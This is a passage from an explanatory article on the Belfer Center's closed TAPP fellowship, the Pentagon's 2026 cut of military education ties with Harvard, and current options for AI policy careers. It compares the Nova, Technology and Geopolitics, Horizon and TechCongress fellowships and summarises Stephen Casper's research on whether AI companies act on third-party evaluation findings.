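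Defenders of such centres usually argue that good advice needs people who know how government works. DIUx is a fair example. Its fast contracts relied on a new method it had developed with an Army contracting office in New Jersey, using powers over prototypes that Congress had recently expanded. An outsider could easily have complained about slow procurement without knowing that those powers existed. But a centre can use experienced people and still disclose their interests, and it can give some of the work to people who have no such interests. TAPP would have been easier to trust if the centre had disclosed who paid for it.

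### The Pentagon breaks with Harvard

The centre's defence links did not protect it when the Pentagon cut academic ties with Harvard. On 6 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ended graduate-level military education, fellowships and certificate programmes at Harvard for active-duty personnel, starting with the 2026–27 academic year. People already enrolled could finish. The Associated Press article *Pentagon says it's cutting ties with 'woke' Harvard, ending military training* (2026) linked the decision to the Trump administration's long dispute with the university.

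Hegseth, who has a master's degree from the Kennedy School, gave his reasons in *Rebuilding the Warrior Ethos in Professional Military Education* (2026), a memo from the Department of War, as the Pentagon has also been called since 2025. He wrote that leading universities too often taught officers "what to think not how to think", that Harvard's faculty was biased against military action, and that its administration had sponsored partnerships with foreign adversaries. He argued that all this lowered the return on the department's spending there. In the department's *War Department Cuts Ties With Harvard University*, he added that officers came back with "heads full of globalist and radical ideologies", and he accused the university of tolerating attacks on Jews and discriminating by race.

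The memo contains no evidence about how Harvard-trained officers perform, which an argument about return on investment needs. Hegseth ordered a comparison of cost and educational value only for the other Ivy League universities and similar institutions, after he had already decided about Harvard. The American Council on Education (2026), which represents American universities, argued that such exchanges benefit both sides and that the decision could politicise the choices open to service members.

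A second memo followed on 27 February. In his *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman Sean Parnell* (2026), Parnell said the department would drop fellowships that no longer met its standards of "rigor, realism, and mission relevance". The cuts covered 93 senior fellowships at 22 institutions. Harvard lost 21, more than any other, according to Insight Into Academia's *Pentagon Cancels Nearly 100 Military Fellowships at Ivy League and Elite Universities*.

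At the Belfer Center, the order stopped new entries to the National Security Fellowship, which Graham Allison and the historian Ernest May had founded more than forty years earlier. The armed services and intelligence agencies nominated the fellows, who spent ten months taking courses at Harvard and nearby universities, joining the centre's working groups and running a seminar on defence for other students. The year counted as an approved alternative to a senior war college, according to the Belfer Center's *National Security Fellowship*, so the fellowship was the kind of programme Hegseth had in mind.

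The last class before the break had a dozen officers, and more than 800 people had taken part in the programme since 1984. Speakers at a farewell reception that spring called the change a hiatus, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard leaders salute National Security Fellows* (2026). Meghan O'Sullivan told the fellows that the centre valued "the bridge between practice and ideas and scholarship" and that they embodied it. She added that more than half of the Kennedy School's students come from abroad, and that many had never expected to befriend an American officer. The break also affects fellowship director Eric Rosenbach's defence and technology programme, because the fellows had helped with its events and publications.

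The order's effect on degree students was less clear. *Why the Pentagon Is Cutting Off Harvard and What That Means* (2026) interpreted it as ending sponsorship but still letting service members attend in their own time and at their own expense. But when reporters asked the Pentagon to explain, a spokesperson had "nothing to add", according to WBUR's *Harvard Kennedy School offers contingency plans to military students*. The department's training of undergraduates as officers seemed unaffected, Harvard Magazine reported in *U.S. Military to Sever Some Academic Ties with Harvard, Hegseth Says*.

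The Kennedy School had much to lose because it had enrolled about 500 active-duty members, reservists and veterans over the previous decade and 8% of its current degree students had a military connection. On 4 March its dean, Jeremy Weinstein, wrote to active-duty applicants that they could defer a place for up to four years instead of the usual one. They could also ask for a fast decision from public policy schools at Chicago, Tufts, Texas or Michigan, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Kennedy School Offers Contingency Plans for U.S. Military Applicants*. These options were practical, though a deferral helps only if the policy changes within those four years.

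The school had also launched a scholarship, the American Service Fellowship, in July 2025, before the order. It gives 50 mid-career public servants $100,000 each towards a one-year master's degree and reserves half the places for veterans, reservists and active-duty members. Pazzanese (2026) reported in *Helping vets, other public servants take next step in leadership* that the first class had arrived by autumn 2026. One fellow, Gannon Hendrick, had retired as a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve before enrolling because he could not tell whether the order covered reservists or people paying their own way. He described his worry in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Kennedy School American Service Fellows Praise Opportunity Amid Federal Layoffs* (2026). The February memo mentions only active-duty members, so he may not have needed to retire, but his caution was understandable because the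 Pentagon was refusing to clarify.

In July 2026 the Pentagon chose the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Virginia Tech as the first new hosts for its senior fellowships, according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Picks New DOD University Partners After Dumping Ivy League Schools*. By November it had shown no sign of reversing its decision on Harvard. The scholarship can keep some military experience in the Kennedy School's classrooms, but retired officers, unlike most National Security Fellows, do not take what they learn back to a command.

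## What it offered people seeking AI policy careers, and what has replaced it

A resident fellow got most of a year to work on one problem, a mentor, something to publish and Harvard's name on a CV. Through Carter and the non-resident fellows, resident fellows could also meet people who had run technology offices in government. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Technology and Public Purpose Fellowship at Harvard Belfer Center* (2022), an entry in a directory of civic technology projects, described the fellowship as training in technology policy analysis for government and industry. TAPP did not place fellows in jobs, so they had to use that training to find posts themselves.

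A fellowship year could benefit someone who already knew the field and lacked only a published argument or a few introductions. It did not give engineers with no congressional experience a chance to work in a congressional office.

### Where the fellows went

Aviv Ovadya is the clearest case of a resident fellow who went on to AI governance. He founded and runs the AI & Democracy Foundation, which looks for ways to govern and align AI through citizens' deliberation, partly by using AI tools to help people deliberate. This work follows on from the citizens' assemblies he proposed for Facebook while at TAPP. He is also affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Aviv Ovadya*.

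He already had experience in the field, though. The Belfer Center's *Aviv Ovadya* lists an earlier fellowship at Columbia University, a post as founding chief technologist of a social media centre at the University of Michigan, and consulting for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies on responsible practice. He also arrived with an early version of the assembly proposal. TAPP probably gave him time to develop the idea and a respected place to publish it, but he might well have gone into AI governance without it.

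The same problem arises with Sarah Hubbard. Before TAPP she had built AI products at Apple and Microsoft, worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and done research with a technology policy lab at the University of Washington, according to the *About the Authors* note in one of her TAPP publications. She also held a second Harvard fellowship while at TAPP, so any policy job she took afterwards would have several possible explanations. Conrad Kramer came to TAPP as a successful founder and worked on solar energy, so a later job at an AI company would be weak evidence for TAPP as a route into AI policy.

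Most non-resident fellows did not need TAPP as a route into technology governance. According to the Belfer Center, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Facebook's former responsible AI lead, was already on the board of the Partnership on AI when TAPP appointed him, and Marc Lanoue, a non-resident fellow from 2020, was an antitrust attorney at the Federal Trade Commission. Such people should not be counted as TAPP's successes, because they were working in the field before they became fellows.

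The Belfer Center does not appear to have published a tally of what TAPP fellows did next, so an applicant could not look up how many had moved into AI governance, government or AI companies. The centre did count more than 1,700 former fellows and staff across all its programmes, but it placed them in government, academia, non-profits and the private sector, categories that cover almost all employers. In 2023 it also named four alumni who had won prominent government posts that year. Two were former senior fellows who became deputy secretaries of state. The other two had run the centre's projects on cybersecurity and on defending elections, and joined the federal cybersecurity agency. The centre did not link any of the four to TAPP.

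Even a full list of the fellows' later jobs would not show how much the fellowship helped them, because TAPP chose people who were likely to succeed without it. A fair test would compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but the centre did not report what those applicants went on to do.

### How career guides treated it

*Tech Policy Opportunities*, a list from the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, included TAPP under academic opportunities. The same section listed a fellowship for Berkeley graduate students and another Harvard programme, on technology and human rights. The lab described the list as non-exhaustive and did not rank the entries, so inclusion was a weak endorsement.

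A guide to US policy fellowships from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, was more selective. It highlighted seven programmes for people worried about emerging technologies such as AI, but not TAPP. The guide focused on full-time placements, which TAPP did not offer, so the omission was not necessarily a judgement on its quality.

TAPP is also missing from the guide's database of about 50 programmes. This may be a matter of timing, because some entries have deadlines in 2024, and by then there was no TAPP fellowship to list. The omission would be more telling if the fellowship had still been running, since the database includes research posts at Princeton University and the Council on Foreign Relations.

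Other lists still included the fellowship after TAPP closed. The CITRIS Policy Lab's did in October 2025, more than two years later, and the Civic Tech Field Guide's did in June 2026, in an entry last changed in November 2022. For readers who find TAPP on such a list, the Belfer Center's fellowships page is a better place to look.

### What the Belfer Center offers now

Eric Rosenbach's Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy program, launched in 2023, covers some of the same technologies from a military angle. It has published research and hosted speakers such as General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command. The program is useful to people already at Harvard, but it is not a new version of the TAPP fellowship.

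The Program on Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy (ETSAGP), launched in September 2024, is a more plausible successor to TAPP. Stephanie Carter, Ash Carter's widow, said at its launch that it would "pick up the thread of work" from his last years. Its director is J. Michael McQuade, who had held leadership posts at Carnegie Mellon University and served on the president's council of science advisers. Mao and Patel reported in *Harvard Kennedy School Belfer Center Launches New Program On Technology and Public Policy* that the first class would have six fellows. Their subjects included AI in diplomacy, civil disobedience in cybersecurity, and the rivalry between the United States and China in space and biotechnology.

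TAPP's residents mostly studied how technology affects people within a country, through platforms, city surveillance or internet access. ETSAGP instead focuses mainly on relations between states, and its research initiatives are AI and statecraft, biotechnology and health, and space policy, according to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy*.

ETSAGP also recruits different people from TAPP, which had no degree requirement and whose second class the Belfer Center called "practitioners". ETSAGP's main award, the Technology and Geopolitics Fellowship, is for scholars, and few of TAPP's fellows would have qualified for it. Doctoral students must have passed their general examinations before the appointment starts and made significant progress on their dissertations. Postdoctoral applicants should normally have received their degree within the last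 five years.

The Belfer Center's Technology and Geopolitics Fellowship lasts ten months, from September to June. For 2026–27, it offered up to about $70,000 for predoctoral fellows and $80,000 for postdoctoral fellows, plus a workspace and small grants for travel and research. The centre asks applicants whether they need full or partial funding, and it may offer some an unpaid, non-resident place. Doctoral students do not receive employee benefits. They should ideally finish their dissertations during the year, while postdoctoral fellows should produce a book or another substantial publication.

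Applications for 2027–28 closed on 1 December 2026, with recommendation letters due by 15 December, according to the Belfer Center's *Fellowships*. If the centre keeps to its usual calendar, applicants can next apply in autumn 2027, for a start in September 2028.

The practitioners TAPP used to recruit now have the Nova Fellowship, which the Belfer Center (2026) announced in April for senior innovators from the private sector. Meghan O'Sullivan justified it much as Carter had justified TAPP, arguing that private companies now drive most of the important technology, so a centre that wants to limit the harm it does needs people from those companies.

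Nova is a much smaller commitment than a TAPP year. Fellows serve part-time for three to ten months and must be in Cambridge for at least 30% of that period, or about four weeks of a three-month term. They have to produce a policy paper, a workshop or something similar, and spend time with students. The Belfer Center's *Nova Fellowship* lists a desk, a student research assistant and perhaps some travel money, but no stipend. In practice, that limits the fellowship to people with savings or an employer willing to keep paying them.

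Employer funding can create a conflict of interest. An engineer on an AI company's payroll may know exactly which rules would work, but also which ones would cost the company most. Nova fellows must follow Harvard's policies on conflicts of interest and public disclosure, which helps, but readers of their papers will still want to know who paid their salaries. The Belfer Center was still recruiting the first class in October 2026, so there is no record to judge yet.

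### Stephen Casper and research on AI companies

The Kennedy School now has a specialist in the safety of general-purpose AI models, a subject TAPP's resident projects did not cover. Stephen Casper, an assistant professor of public policy, is a computer scientist with an MIT doctorate who did a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. According to the Harvard Kennedy School's page *Stephen Casper*, he "never has and never will work for big tech", whereas Carter had built TAPP on close contact with industry.

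Casper and Anka Reuel lead the Technical AI Governance Research Lab at the Belfer Center. The lab studies how AI systems behave, how people use them and which attempts to govern them work. One of its projects, the AI Observatory, collected 85,633 conversational turns from seven datasets that users had agreed to share. According to the Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research*, the method Anthropic uses for its published reports on how people use its models would have filtered out 48% of the Observatory's conversations, skewing the results towards work. A government relying on company reports could therefore miss much of what people do with AI in private.

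In November 2026 Casper and three co-authors published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study of whether AI companies act when outsiders find something dangerous in their models. They gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. They picked out 211 findings that were adverse, rested on empirical tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of the companies' own safety frameworks.

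Of those, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the measure publicly and attributed it explicitly. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%). Some kind of policy uptake by governments followed 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

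The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on without acknowledging them. If an outside group finds that a model gives dangerous advice about pathogens, and the company adds a filter a week later without mentioning the group, the public is safer, but under the study's definition the company has not responded. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the 154 cases, if any, are like this.

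Still, that uncertainty is a large part of the problem. Carter had expected a mix of regulation and self-governance to produce good outcomes, but outsiders have little reason to trust self-governance if they cannot see a company fixing what they reported. Casper and his co-authors compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal rules on access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Companies could give a regulator the details in confidence, which would largely meet any objection that publishing every fix would show attackers where to look.

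Casper's group gives people seeking AI policy careers practice in researching the AI systems that governments are now trying to regulate, which TAPP rarely did. He also supervises researchers in Boston through MATS, a training programme in AI safety. The MATS page *Stephen Casper* lists possible projects on whether companies apply safeguards in practice, how to prevent AI incidents, and technical ambiguities in AI laws.

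### Placement fellowships

A placement fellowship puts a person to work in a policy office from the start. Horizon, which grew out of a fellowship run by the funder Open Philanthropy, places people in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. TechCongress places technologists as advisers to members of Congress. The table compares both programmes with the two Belfer fellowships. The terms of the placement programmes come from rounds between 2022 and 2024, so applicants should check the current details.

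| | Technology and Geopolitics | Nova | Horizon | TechCongress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Advanced doctoral students and recent PhDs | Technologists and scientists, preferably senior and from the private sector | Early- and mid-career people with at least a bachelor's degree | Technologists with 2–6 years' experience, or 7 and over |
| Length | 10 months | 3–10 months, part-time | 1–2 years, full-time | 10 months (junior) or 12 (senior), full-time |
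| Pay | Up to about $70,000 or $80,000 | No stipend mentioned | Funded | Funded |
| Citizenship | No requirement in the call | No requirement in the call | US work authorisation, with stricter rules for some offices | Citizens, green card holders and others free to work for any US employer |
| Work | Own research | Own policy project | A job in a host office | A job in Congress |

Horizon generally cannot sponsor visas, and some posts in federal agencies require a security clearance. The Belfer fellowships are therefore more open to foreigners, although they would still need a visa to live in Cambridge.

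For someone who wants to work in government, a placement is usually the better choice. The fellow learns how an office makes decisions, and a manager there can watch them work and perhaps hire them. Horizon and TechCongress have also published biographies of their fellows, so an applicant can see what individual fellows are doing now. Like a list of TAPP alumni, these biographies can't show how much the fellowship helped, because both programmes choose able people who might have reached Washington anyway. But every fellow who completes a placement has worked in a policy office, while a TAPP fellow could finish the year without doing so.

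A clear advantage of a research fellowship is freedom. Ovadya could argue for taking decisions away from Facebook's managers without a senator's approval, while an adviser in Congress works on what the member needs that week. People who already have an idea worth developing may be better off at Harvard, at least for a year.

### Three applicants

The Technology and Geopolitics Fellowship would suit a political science doctoral student who has passed her general examinations and is writing about export controls on AI chips, but she would have missed the deadline and could not start until September 2028. If she finishes her doctorate before then, she can apply for the higher postdoctoral stipend. If she is still a student, she should find out who will pay for her health insurance, since the fellowship does not provide benefits. She will need three references and a writing sample with no co-authors.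 If she would rather advise officials than become a professor, Horizon makes more sense, provided she can work in the United States.

A senior engineer with fifteen years at technology companies has more choice. He can apply to Nova at any time, with a CV, two short statements, a plan for his time in Cambridge and two references. Nova is enough if he wants to write one good paper on testing AI models and then go back to his job. If he wants to leave industry for government, a year in Congress through TechCongress will teach him more, though he will have to stop working for his company. An engineer whose visa ties him to one employer could not take the TechCongress place and would need to check whether his visa allows even a part-time post at Harvard.

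The Belfer Center has the least to offer an early-career programmer with a bachelor's degree and three years' experience. She is not a scholar in the sense the Technology and Geopolitics Fellowship requires, and Nova prefers senior people. TAPP's rules would have let her apply, but its later classes consisted almost entirely of people with established careers, so she has lost less from its closure than it seems. Her best options are Horizon and the junior track at TechCongress, if she has the right to work in the United States.

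If she does not, or if neither takes her, she could study for a master's degree at the Kennedy School. In 2023 the Belfer Center gave some master's students tuition support, a faculty mentor and a place on a research team through the Belfer Young Leaders Fellowship. If she meets the entry requirements, Casper's projects at MATS would give her research experience sooner and make good use of her programming, but she would still have to find a policy job afterwards.
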